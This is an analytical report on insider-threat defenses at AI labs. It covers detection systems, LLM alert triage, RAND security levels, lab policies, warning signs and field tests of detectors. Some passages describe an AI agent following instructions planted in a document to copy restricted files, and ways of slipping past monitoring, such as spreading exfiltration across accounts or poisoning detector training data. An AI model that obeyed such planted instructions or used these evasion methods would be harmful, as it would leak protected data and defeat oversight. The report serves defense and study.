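| Chat | Messages, attachments and channel members | A restricted file goes to a channel with outside guests | A contractor joined the channel last week |
| Laptops | Programs, file copies and connected devices | A restricted file moves to removable storage | A researcher takes slides to a conference |

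If a lab with 3,000 staff uses a general score that flags 1 percent of them each week, it will get 30 alerts a week, or 1,560 a year. If the 40 people who can move weights make 500 transfers a year between them, and five transfers go to an unlisted destination by mistake, a rule that flags unlisted destinations will produce five false alarms a year.

The difference arises because honest staff do almost nothing that can trigger the weights rule. Most of them have no access to the weights, and those who do rarely need to send them anywhere new. These alerts are also quicker to resolve. An investigator can look up the destination and ask who approved the transfer, whereas for an alert about unusual reading they have to reconstruct what someone was working on that week.

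The same arithmetic produces more false alarms at a large company. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a system that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 10 million daily events will generate 10,000 alerts a day. They write that rules for specific, known behavior can be excellent at catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. But a company's systems and its attackers' methods change too fast for anyone to write rules that cover everything. Rules also need maintenance, and OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists measuring and tuning them among the duties.

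A narrow rule works well for model weights because a lab can keep them in a few places. No single event shows that a research idea has left the lab, so a general score may be the only automated check on someone who is quietly collecting ideas.

A lab can keep the workload manageable by limiting the number of reviews. Kantchelian and colleagues designed Facade so that analysts review the ten highest-ranked people each day, leaving out anyone they reviewed in the past week. This caps the workload whatever the company's size, but it also means that ten people come under review even on a day when nobody has done anything wrong.

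### Language models that review alerts

Companies have begun to use language models for triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives an example in which the model receives the alert, the last 25 events behind it, and the person's role, team, usual hours and on-call status. The model must return a verdict of malicious, benign or needs review, with a confidence level, the relevant events and a summary of no more than two sentences. The on-call status could help the model judge an alert about a researcher who logs in at 3 a.m. to rescue a training run.

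In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models investigate alerts, using 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. All five common designs they tested missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. The models often closed an alert because a search had returned nothing, even when they had searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to check its own work made the results worse. In one design, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

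Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model proposes a decision, another argues against it, and a third decides between them and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The system missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

The result is less impressive than it looks because two detection rules, both for web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. An analyst who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2 percent of the attack alerts. The attack also came from outside, with scans and error messages that an employee using normal access would not produce. With an insider, it is usually hard to tell whether the person had a good reason for their actions, and that information may not be in any log the model can search.

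### When an AI agent uses a person's account

Directive 504 requires agencies to link each record to a specific user. That link is less informative when the user has an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by opening files and running commands. Suppose Hale asks an agent to tidy up an old project, and it copies restricted files to a shared folder. If the agent works under his account, the log shows only that his account copied them. Hale may have ordered the copying, the agent may have misunderstood him, or it may have followed instructions that someone else planted in a document. An investigator would need Hale's request and a record of the agent's steps to determine which happened.

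AI agents also distort the baselines. An agent may open more files in an hour than its user does in a month, which could trigger an alert on the first day. If the system then counts that activity as normal for the user, it becomes less sensitive to what the person does. Facade does not readily solve this, because it describes users by their colleagues and an agent has none. Kantchelian and colleagues call the representation of AI agents an open question. CISA's revised guide covers the wider subject of machine identities, meaning accounts that belong to software, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

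A lab can make attribution easier by giving each agent its own account, linking that account to the person who started the agent, and storing the agent's instructions with the activity log. It can also limit what that account can open, so that an agent cleaning up old code has no access to the weights. The narrow rule on weights works without a baseline for the agent, because it applies to any transfer to an unapproved destination.

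## What do AI labs do now?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they guard against insider threats, and both have hired many more people for this work in 2026. They reveal much less about how often they repeat checks on staff, what they record, or whom they have caught. RAND's 2024 advice is the closest thing labs have to a common standard.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

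| Level | Attackers it should stop | New vetting measures | New monitoring measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | None | A log of which account reached the weights, and when |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | None | Monitoring software on any device that joins the internal network; records of every sensitive interaction |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Background checks for all staff; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems | An insider-risk program; automatic detection of anomalies; people who review samples of the activity |
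| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A reliability program for staff with direct access to the weights; occasional integrity tests | A program of the standard the government requires for classified data, covering everyone with internal access; logs that nobody can edit |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None | Nobody works with the weights alone |

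RAND leaves insiders out of level 2 even though it considers them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level. A lab could therefore fully meet level 2 and still have little defense against its own engineers.

The screening at level 3 resembles more frequent periodic reinvestigation rather than continuous vetting, because the lab could still learn of an arrest almost six months late. RAND mostly refers labs to the government guides for the content of an insider-risk program.

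Level 3 relies at least as much on limiting what trusted staff can do. No more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 others may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

RAND's example of such a restriction is an allowance of 1 gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one insider would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the file or less, and copying a tenth would take about eight years. But 50 accounts, the number in RAND's example, could together copy that tenth in two months and 60 percent of the model in a year. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent. The allowance is therefore strong protection against one dishonest researcher, but weak protection against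 a foreign service that has taken over dozens of accounts, unless the lab also enforces the limit on total output.

At level 4, RAND bases the reliability program on the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND recommends the integrity tests because at least some forms have deterred misconduct, though it concedes that nobody knows how well they predict behavior. It also wants the security team to be able to veto decisions that developers, product managers or executives prefer. No lab could reach level 5 when RAND wrote the report.

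RAND's experts agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the higher ones. Some insisted that a lab cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The most controversial measures at levels 4 and 5 were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

No public register shows which level each lab has reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on level 5, put most leading labs between the end of level 2 and a solid level 3. A few might have started on level 4, and some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate and is now a year and a half old.

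The task force, a group of about 40 people, wants US labs to have the option of level 5 by 2028. Thiergart doubts they can reach it by copying the government. Security clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and the strict separation of information in secret government programs would take too much time away from research. Labs would need new ways of vetting people, but the talk included no details of them.

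### What the safety frameworks cover

Most leading labs publish a safety framework, a policy that links a model's safeguards to how dangerous its capabilities are. These frameworks differ in which insiders they cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the most explicit about exclusions. In version 2.2, the ASL-3 security standard (a level in Anthropic's own scheme, not RAND's level 3) covered ordinary employees but excluded "sophisticated" and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who had continuing access to systems that process the model weights, or who could request temporary access, so the standard left out the people who could most easily steal the weights.

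Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two controls that still affect these excluded insiders: a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and a rule that a second person must approve access. Both would slow an engineer with legitimate access, but Anthropic declined to promise that they would stop one.

Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the new text, the company's security must now protect against insider threats. Anthropic also recommends that the industry guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4.

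The second part is advice to the industry, which is weaker than a commitment by Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, likewise puts recommendations for the industry and the company's own safety roadmap in separate chapters.

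Blockchain News reports that one of Anthropic's goals on that roadmap is to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for insider threats. Such records would make research staff's work far more visible to their employer.

The 2025 frameworks of the other labs gave less detail about insiders:

| Lab | What its 2025 framework promised or recommended | What this means for insiders |
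| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | RAND's level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks; levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research | RAND's level 2 excludes them; level 3 includes them |
| Meta | Access to the riskiest models only for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft | Fewer people could steal a model, but the framework did not separate insiders from other thieves |
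| xAI | Security good enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state | This could cover an employee acting alone, but not one working for a government |
| OpenAI | Stronger security controls for more capable models, without RAND's levels | No stated division between insiders it could stop and those it could not |

Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic's went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, so a comparison like this one soon goes out of date.

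OpenAI has since made the broadest claim of the five. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's security program protects against attacks from insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Anthropic's 2025 promise was narrower but more useful to outsiders, because the company identified the cases where it expected its defenses might fail.

### Statements, filings and job advertisements

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear from this statement whether the vetting is a single background check or continues after hiring, for example through monthly searches of court records.

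Anthropic gave more detail about the threat when it listed its shares in November. Its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, says people seeking jobs "under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects this to continue. The filing also warns that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose such risks to investors, so the warning is good evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously. It doesn't show how many false applicants the company has caught, or whether it hired any.

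False identities are a particular problem for continuous vetting. If an applicant uses a real person's name and documents, the system will keep checking the real person's arrests and debts, and the records may stay clean for years while the lab learns nothing about the employee. Confirming an employee's identity therefore matters more than repeating the record checks often.

Job advertisements are some of the best public evidence of how OpenAI vets and monitors its staff. Its advertisement for an insider-threat engineer mentions background checks for applicants. The engineer would work with the human resources and legal departments on investigations, and would need to be able to balance preventive controls against the friction they cause for users.

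Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese commentary on hiring insider investigators, describes several other advertisements. OpenAI wants a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

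An Anthropic advertisement for an insider-risk investigator lists duties much like those of a government insider-threat hub. The investigator reviews technical alerts, runs cases from start to finish, conducts sensitive interviews with employees, and looks into outsiders who may be targeting employees. Both companies ask for experience with data-loss prevention and behavior analytics, which suggests they use these tools or plan to. Anthropic also expects the investigator to use its own model, Claude, to speed up cases.

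Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these hiring figures, which Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforce data. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

These numbers show a real change in priorities, but they are a rough guide to how many people look for insider threats. Counterintelligence also includes work on outside threats, such as the Anthropic engineer who will track foreign hacking groups. The companies are also growing, and without total staff numbers nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to that growth. For comparison, RAND's level 3 calls for a whole security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger, which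 would be 150 people at a lab of 3,000.

More investigators may not help if executives can ignore them. Huxiu quotes a security recruiter who says security teams have no veto and executives do as they like, the opposite of what RAND recommends at level 4. In the same article, the chief security officer of Verkada, which sells security systems, advises that companies whose work affects national security should check applicants' finances and social media, use lie detectors where necessary, and keep checking employees' finances after hiring. Of the proposals for private companies here, his is closest to the government's continuous vetting, but it is one executive's opinion and does not describe what AI labs do.

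### Divided projects and shared code

Journalists have learned more about restrictions on access than about vetting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, about "tenting" at OpenAI, a system in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024. The company also reportedly introduced stricter staff vetting, fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, and a rule that internal systems cannot connect to the internet without permission.

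Tenting would make it harder for Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, to read another team's design documents. It would also make monitoring easier, because an attempt to open a tented project is a specific event that a narrow rule can detect. But it would hinder colleagues who have good reasons to read those documents. SiliconANGLE reports that the system slowed work and made collaboration between teams harder. One source said "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began to give people access to only the parts they needed.

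By November 2026, the divisions were also physical. Constantin relays another Financial Times report that OpenAI has "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) is a Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne, that followed the discovery of a hidden recorder in an OpenAI conference room. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that some staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

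Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could find technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly, which weakens any control that depends on secrets being hard to find.

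OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository holds only part of its code and does not contain the critical details of its models or their weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another person told Reuters that in August a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure.

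The two accounts can both be true. OpenAI could have tented a few projects while leaving everything else open to most engineers, and its practices changed over the several years the complaints cover. The accounts differ on how much an outsider could learn from what remained open. The complaint concerned the technical details of projects, so OpenAI's assurance about the weights does not fully answer it. Only someone who could inspect the repository and its access lists could settle the question.

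### What outsiders cannot check

The frameworks, filings and advertisements are public, and several people have described OpenAI's offices and code. These sources don't show how many employees at each lab can reach the weights, which records the vetting covers, or how soon anyone reads an alert. They also don't give a hit rate or a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell from a lab's statements how well its monitoring works.

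Outside reviewers may eventually fill some of these gaps. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic will publish risk reports every three to six months and let external reviewers see versions with few or no redactions. The reviewers will then publish their criticisms. This will reveal more about insiders if the reports include evidence from the security team, such as test results, rather than only describing its procedures.

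According to Huxiu, the security company Cathedral attacked software that other companies supply to Anthropic for human resources, customer records and IT, as part of Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, employees' pay and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that the test involved "limited" systems and did not reach model weights or code. Because Cathedral started from outside, the test is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would notice a dishonest employee. But it suggests that personnel records may be less well protected than the weights.

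RAND's level 3 includes a more relevant test, in which the lab gives employee credentials to an expert outside team that then tries to steal the weights. If the lab repeated the exercise with different attack methods, it could publish the share of attempts its staff detected without revealing its detection methods.

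## Do behavioral warning signs identify insiders in advance?

Warning signs are common among insiders who have been caught, but researchers have not shown that these signs can be used to identify insiders in advance. Insider-risk programs rely on the signs to decide which employees and alerts to examine more closely. Most of the evidence comes from case files that investigators compiled after an arrest, when they already knew the outcome.

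### The critical-path model

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in 2015 in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, is an influential account of how an employee turns into an insider. Shaw and Sellers reviewed cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence and described four elements that tend to build up in a rough order.

The path starts with a predisposition the person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or contact with people who want what the organization has. Stressors come next, such as a death in the family, debt, or a bad performance review. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, such as quarreling, breaking security rules, or hiding foreign travel. Finally, the organization responds poorly, perhaps by ignoring the behavior, investigating it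 clumsily, or dismissing the person abruptly.

Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk rises as these factors accumulate, and that good management can still take someone off the path. Bad management can also push someone further along it. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and after his capture he said his motive was the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

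Martin Hale, the fictional researcher, fits most of the path well. His debts are a stressor, his arrest and his complaint that the lab owes him are concerning behavior, and his lab does nothing. He fits the first step, a predisposition, badly because he joined with a clean record. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", so they would expect an investigator to find a predisposition in Hale too. The investigator probably would, since their list of predispositions includes anxiety, depression, extreme shyness and family visits to a country associated with an adversary. With a list that broad, an investigator can explain almost any insider after the event, which makes the model hard to test.

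In a later overview of the model, Shaw adds "crime scripts", the steps by which an insider prepares and carries out the act. Honest employees have little reason to take such steps, so they should be better warning signs than a divorce or a debt. But other people often don't see them. Shaw and Sellers cite research on insider attacks in the financial sector, which found that the planning was noticeable in only 37 percent of cases. In 31 percent, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about what the insider was planning or doing.

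### Which signs have support?

Most of the numbers come from two collections of cases. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research body, keeps a database of American spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to describe 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, including leakers and thieves of trade secrets. CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of sabotage, fraud and theft by insiders, and Shaw and Sellers draw on studies of cases like these.

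The table's figures on motives are Herbig's and cover the 67 people who began in 1990 or later. They include a motive if it was the person's only or main one.

| Warning sign | Support among known offenders | Weakness of that support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt | Money was the main motive for 37% | This includes people who wanted more money but had no debts |
| Grievance | Disgruntlement was the main motive for 15%; in an analysis of CERT data, 92% had at least one bad event at work before they passed on secrets | A poor review or a stressful office counts as a bad event |
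| Undisclosed foreign ties | Divided loyalties were the main motive for 35% | This includes loyalty to a cause, and does not show whether the person hid any ties |
| Policy violations | 80% of offenders in one study of computer-related cases had already come to their employer's attention | Lateness and arguments count as well as security breaches |
| Resignation | Many insiders in CERT's cases who stole intellectual property took some of it within 30 days of leaving | Most people resign from a job at some point |

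Debt and foreign ties look well supported as warning signs, but their importance changes over time. Among people who began spying in the 1980s, money was the main motive for 63 percent and divided loyalties for 18 percent. A security office that relied on those cases would have paid too little attention to divided loyalties in later decades. Foreign birth would have been a poor warning sign. Secrecy News reported that an earlier PERSEREC study found 65 percent of American spies were native-born, so an office that focused on immigrants would have missed about two-thirds of them.

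The evidence for unexplained wealth, another traditional sign, is weaker than its reputation. Herbig could determine what 50 recent offenders were paid, and 34 of them received nothing. Some acted out of conviction and never asked for money, and the authorities caught others before they were paid.

Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. Seven had convictions for driving while intoxicated, so Hale's arrest might seem alarming.

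### The problem of studying only known offenders

The alcohol study shows what share of spies drank. A security team needs to know how likely a drinker is to spy, which can be a very different number.

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are insiders, and 9 of those 10 had a bad event at work in the past year. If 10 percent of the honest staff (999 people) also had one, an employee with a bad event has a 9 in 1,008 chance of being an insider, or about 1 in 112. If 60 percent of the honest staff had one, the chance falls to 9 in 6,003, or about 1 in 667, which is not much higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for an employee picked at random. A researcher who studied only the ten insiders would report in both cases that 90 percent of them had a bad event.

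Researchers need a comparison group of honest colleagues to tell these cases apart. Herbig mainly compares spies from different periods. Shaw and Sellers give no figures for how often honest employees show the same signs, though they say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to offend.

Insiders who get caught may also differ from those who don't. In each of Herbig's three periods, surveillance and tips made up roughly three-fifths of the known methods of detection. If colleagues tend to report people who drink at lunch and pick fights, the database will overrepresent them relative to quieter spies. The database also includes many failed spies. Herbig describes an influx in the 1980s of young servicemen who wanted to be spies and were often bad at it, and their habits may be a poor guide to how a competent thief behaves.

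Hindsight affects the evidence too. Herbig's team worked largely from published accounts, and for some offenders the only evidence of motive was what they said after their arrest. Journalists who write about a captured spy look for debts and grudges, but nobody examines the finances of the spy's honest coworkers.

A fairer study would mix offenders' records from before the offence with the records of colleagues in similar jobs, and give them to assessors who don't know who offended. Shaw and Sellers accept that much of this work remains to be done. They describe the science of determining security risks as in its infancy, and they list the order of events on their path as a hypothesis to test.

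### What people knew about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, who looked after computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. Prosecutors said he began posting about four months before the Defense Department learned of the leak on 6 April 2023, according to KEYT, a local news station, but The New York Times reported that he began in February 2022.

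The Air Force inspector general found that the investigation for Jack Teixeira's clearance had identified potential security concerns, but nobody passed the results to his unit, which might otherwise have acted sooner. Prosecutors later said his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and Molotov cocktails.

Continuous vetting almost certainly covered him as well. *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting* (Vergun, 2021) reported that DCSA had enrolled all of the department's roughly 3.6 million cleared staff by October 2021, before the earliest reported date of the leak. There is no public sign that the vetting produced an alert about him.

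Jack Teixeira's colleagues in the Air National Guard saw warning signs that some of them did not report. Memos that prosecutors filed in court describe how a sergeant saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and how his superiors told him to stop. They warned him again in October, and early in 2023 someone saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job. CBS News's *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action* reports that the inspector general found at least four security incidents on which members of the unit did not act properly. Supervisors did not know he was posting documents online, but the inspector general found that three people knew enough that they were required to report him to security officials and deliberately did not. Some members of the unit feared that those officials would overreact. The Air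 National Guard disciplined 15 people.

If the New York Times has the right date, Teixeira had been leaking for about seven months when his superiors wrote the first memo. In that case, the behavior they noticed was part of the offence and could not have predicted it. But the inspector general concluded that a full report from any of the three could still have shortened the leak by several months.

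Some experts think better continuous vetting would have caught Teixeira. Charlie Sowell, a former official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, said in Raw Story's *How the government's social media screening fails to flag extremists from within* that Teixeira's conduct should have triggered an alert in a "really good" system. Federal News Network explained that the actual system did not check social media. Adding those checks might not have been enough, because the Pentagon could not monitor his private chatroom under its existing privacy rules, according to KEYT. The earlier posts described by the New York Times were in a public chatroom, so investigators could have found them if they could connect the account to him.

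The warnings inside his unit were a more promising source. ClearanceJobs (2023) argued that a program combining personnel, security and IT information would have flagged him earlier for more scrutiny. This is plausible, but the program would have depended on the same people who kept their concerns to themselves.

It is also unclear how many other airmen were warned for reading intelligence they did not need, so we don't know how well such warnings distinguish leakers from people who are merely curious. Even without knowing this, his superiors could have restricted his access after the second warning while they found out what he was doing with his notes. The Army made a similar mistake with Chelsea Manning. According to Shaw and Sellers, it took away Manning's weapon after a violent episode and a demotion, but not Manning's access to classified systems.

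### Indicators as a reason to offer help

Defenders of indicators reply that a warning sign should prompt a conversation or an offer of help, and that nobody should treat it as proof of guilt. Shaw and Sellers take roughly this position, recommending their model for assessing employees who have already come to someone's attention and for deciding which cases to investigate first. False alarms matter less on this view, because an honest employee with heavy debts may welcome financial advice.

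Offering help is a good response when the warning sign is a problem worth solving anyway. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. His employer would have had good reason to support him even if he had never spied. An employer can justify such help without evidence that grieving employees are dangerous, as long as they can refuse it and it stays out of their security files.

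The reply doesn't justify ranking staff by risk, which Shaw and Sellers also suggest. An investigator could assign points to each sign, add them up and compare the result with the totals of known offenders. Such a score is a prediction even if it leads only to a friendly chat, so it needs evidence that high scorers offend more often. Shaw and Sellers add that intelligence officers could use the same score to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment. If so, a foreign service that stole a lab's scores could use them to decide which employees to approach first.

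A conversation can also do harm. The case of the dismissed information officer shows that an angry or humiliating conversation can make an insider more dangerous, and an innocent employee may resent even a polite one. If staff expect that admitting to a debt will lead to an investigation, they will hide their debts, much as Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet about him. Shaw and Sellers give no figures for how often help prevents an offence, so the main reason to offer it is that it benefits the employee.

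### Which signs carry over to AI researchers?

Neither collection draws on cases at AI labs, so a lab has to judge each sign by how often its honest researchers would show it.

Sudden wealth is close to useless as a warning sign. A researcher who sells shares after a stock market listing may receive several years' pay in a week, which would make the investor's payments to Hale hard to notice. Serious debt may be rarer among such well-paid people and so slightly more informative, but a failed property purchase is still much more likely to explain it than anything to do with espionage.

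AI lab staff commonly receive offers from competitors and investors, and having parents abroad is also common. A lab can learn more by asking staff to disclose a few specific things, such as paid outside work or a foreign official's request for technical details. If an employee hid a payment that a clear rule required him to report, the lab would have reason to investigate. Phone calls to a mother in Shanghai are not a reason to investigate, and treating them as suspicious could drive away honest staff.

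Grievance is a poor warning sign at an AI lab because researchers argue openly about whether their employer is moving too fast or neglecting safety. A program that counted such complaints against staff would flag many people who are trying to make the company behave better, some of whom may be whistleblowers.

Breaches of security rules are the warning sign that transfers best to AI labs, particularly when they continue after a warning. A researcher may have a good reason to open another team's restricted files once, but few would do it again after their manager had told them to stop. The lab can then remove access without deciding whether the person is a thief. This approach works only if the lab has said which files are off limits. If everyone may read everything, Hale breaks no rule by reading another team's design documents.

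Resignation is too common to reveal much about the person, but security staff can use its date to decide which logs to search. They can check the surrounding weeks for specific events, such as restricted files going to a personal account, without reviewing the rest of the leaver's activity. But a 30-day review would have missed Hale's attempt to upload the training code, which he made four months before he resigned.

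## How well do detection systems perform in tests?

In the few published tests on real workplaces, detection systems found most of the simulated insiders when analysts could review more than 1 percent of staff each day, but only about a quarter when analysts could review less than 0.01 percent. The tests use simulated insiders because real ones are rare and employers seldom share the records. Most other research uses an imaginary company, where detectors score much higher.

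### Simulated thieves on real networks

ELICIT was a prototype detection system developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Maloof and Stephens (2007) recorded 284 days of traffic on a company's internal network, covering more than 3,900 users. ELICIT ran 76 checks, such as whether someone had printed to a distant printer or searched for the word "proprietary", and combined the results into a threat score for each person.

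A red team (people who play the attackers) then acted out thefts based on real spy cases. They used their own accounts on the live network and chose their own methods. An intermediary removed the traces of each theft from the logs, put them back one theft at a time, and told the researchers only which month to search. ELICIT flagged the thief on 16 of the 19 days when a thief was active, or 84 percent. On average, it scored 1,548 people a day and flagged 23 of them, a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent.

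The ranking was better than these figures suggest. On 15 of the 19 days, the thief had the highest or second-highest score in the company. An analyst who reviewed two people a day would therefore have found almost as much as one who reviewed all 23.

However, the result depends on only six thefts, of which ELICIT detected five. It missed the theft most relevant to an AI lab, in which software was taken from an internal repository, because the developers had designed their checks for documents. Maloof and Stephens also left out two thefts because an incorrect web setting had accidentally sent the traffic around their sensors. A real thief might do this on purpose, and counting both as misses would lower the result to five out of eight. The red team also kept their thefts separate from their ordinary work, which a careful insider would not do.

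DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a larger test. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested a system called PRODIGAL on two months of records from about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. Software on their computers logged around 1,000 actions per person per day. A red team led by CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group that collects insider cases, added invented thefts to the records of real employees. In the main plot, three colleagues conspire to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The researchers learned which records contained the invented thefts only after producing their results.

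The red team planted 13 insiders in September 2012 and 6 in October. The table compares two of the detectors. The first looks for any unusual day, and the second for one employee leading a small group that steals files. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen insider's day scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent day. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

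| Detector and month | AUC | Insider days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any unusual day, September (98 insider days) | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Group led by one employee, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| Any unusual day, October (44 insider days) | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Group led by one employee, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Despite the first detector's high AUC of 0.979, analysts would have had to review 5,000 days of individual employees' activity to find 37 of the 44 insider days in October, or about 160 reviews for every day of the month. The workload is this large because there are so many innocent days. One of the datasets contained 131,729 days of individual activity, and in a dataset of that size an AUC of 0.979 means that about 2,800 innocent days rank above an insider's day on average.

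The second detector had a lower AUC but did better at the top of the list, the part analysts have time to read. This supports the case for narrow rules, but the detector's pattern closely resembled the planted plot. The researchers had not seen the plot, but they and the red team both drew on documented cases. A detector for suspicious web use did no better than guessing, because the plot involved little web activity.

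Ranking people monthly took less work. In October, each of the two groups of conspirators had at least one member ranked 30th or 31st on one of four lists. An analyst who read the top 31 names on all four lists, at most 124 people, would have seen a member of each group.

Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments, so some detectors could have done well by chance. Later work partly addresses this concern. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues tested detectors on eight months of real records with plots that the developers had not anticipated. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* extends this work to 16 months. It reports that a combination of detectors came within 5 percent of the best individual detectors, which the researchers could identify only afterwards.

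ELICIT's logs date from about 2005 and PRODIGAL's from 2012, long before employees could have AI agents search files for them. Google's test of Facade appears to be the newest published field test of this kind. Kantchelian and colleagues first released the results in 2024 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026.

In a test of the detection system Facade, 15 Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some of them targeted AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Google has more than 100,000 employees, and Facade found three or four of the volunteers at ten reviews a day, or roughly 140 over the two weeks. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that an analyst who reviewed one of the volunteers would recognise the attack, so the real detection rate might be lower.

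Facade's hit rate is far below ELICIT's, but Facade had a harder task. ELICIT flagged about one active user in 67 each day, whereas Google's analysts could review fewer than one employee in 10,000. At a lab with 3,000 staff, ten reviews a day would cover one person in 300, so Facade might catch a larger share of insiders there. But it would have much less data to learn from, and nobody has published a test at that scale.

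Kantchelian and colleagues at Google also tested what happens when past thefts contaminate the training data. They added copies of the volunteers' attacks to the data and labelled them as normal activity. Facade still detected some of the attacks with four copies of each in the data, but it did worse than chance with 256. An insider who has stolen in the same way for years may therefore be harder to detect than one who has just started.

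### The same task with different intentions

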